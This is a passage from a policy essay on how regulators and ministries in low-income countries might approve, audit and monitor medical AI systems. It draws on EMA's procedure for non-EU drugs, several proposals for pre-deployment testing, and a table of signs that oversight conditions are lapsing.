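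Companies have rarely used the procedure. Harvey counts 18 medicines with an opinion, seven of them later withdrawn or surrendered, and about 400 national authorisations in more than 115 countries. Citeline's *EMA Recharges Role In Non-EU Drug Approvals* reported that an earlier review had found flaws that made the procedure unattractive to many companies. One attraction is that WHO can add medicines with an opinion to its list of approved products without another full review.

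AI could have a similar procedure, but an AI model, unlike a tablet, may change after approval. A developer might even replace it twice during a 210-day review, so the regulator would need to approve a particular version, along with the tests that later versions must pass and a list of changes that require a new review. It would also need people who can judge answers in Hausa, which European agencies don't have. A system that only reads X-rays would be a sensible first candidate, and the adviser would be much harder to review. Experts from the countries that will use the system should have votes, because they know which advice a family there can follow. Developers would have little reason to volunteer for review unless large buyers, such as the Global Fund or the Gates Foundation, paid only for approved systems.

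### Proposals for audits and evaluation

WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle text, images and speech, recommended that governments require independent audits after large-scale releases, with published results broken down by user group. This is the right kind of requirement, but WHO can't enforce it and many ministries have nobody to carry it out.

In *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations*, a law dissertation from Kenya's Strathmore University, Gitau (2025) proposes compulsory testing for local conditions before medical AI reaches African patients. Governments would supply data and verify developers' own assessments, with incentives for private evaluators. Foreign testers could easily miss some of the local risks Gitau lists, such as dangerous combinations of prescribed drugs and traditional remedies. However, a duty to test everything before release could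 keep useful tools out of countries with few evaluators. A law that let the evidence build up in stages would avoid much of that problem.

In *The Safety Illusion*, Nafuka proposes that ministries in southern Africa demand safety certificates from vendors. The certificates would be based on a "Minimum Viable Audit" that looks for failures such as advice to use an intensive care unit that doesn't exist. Nafuka is right that the vendor should bear the burden of proof, since it knows more and has more money than the ministry. But a vendor that writes its own test can choose one it will pass. The certificate would be more trustworthy if the vendor paid for it but the ministry chose the tester and kept some of the questions secret.

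Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants, include its cost in the project's budget and agree on publication before anyone knows the results. They earn their living from audits, so they have an interest in the proposal, but their experience supports agreeing on publication in advance. The funder of their audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will get worse, published the report, including its warning that the system most often underestimated the danger to younger women. The child-welfare audit, which they considered more alarming, went to the authorities in March 2020 and was never published.

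They also carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with a German development agency and published the method. A shared evaluation body could build on this work by maintaining test questions in Hausa, Swahili or Bengali for several countries. It would need more than one funder, because a body that depends on a single developer or foundation may hesitate to fail that funder's project.

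### How the conditions fail

Even well-written conditions can lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. The ministry should look for these signs:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Permanent pilot | The ministry renews the release without any new results |
| Missing incident data | The developer reports no serious errors, although about 160 a day would be normal |
| Use beyond the tested purpose | Callers ask about ages or illnesses that the tests left out |
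| Unannounced model change | Answers to the fixed questions suddenly differ |
| Human help only on paper | Nobody answers when the ministry rings the nurse line |
| Buried audit | The evaluators have finished, but nobody may publish the report |

People can easily use a tool beyond its tested purpose. The developers of the child-welfare system left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training and test data, but the system still scored them every month. Ong and colleagues point out that regulators have no good way to track such uses of language models. The adviser's developer can track them better because it can see what callers ask about. If a tenth of the questions concern pregnancy and nobody has tested the adviser on that topic, the developer can send those callers to a nurse until someone tests it.

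The permanent pilot is harder to end because everyone who could end it benefits from it. The developer keeps receiving data, the donor can report a success, and the ministry avoids paying for the full standard. The ministry should therefore let a panel that has no stake in the project and includes patients from the districts decide whether to renew the pilot, and should publish the panel's reasons.
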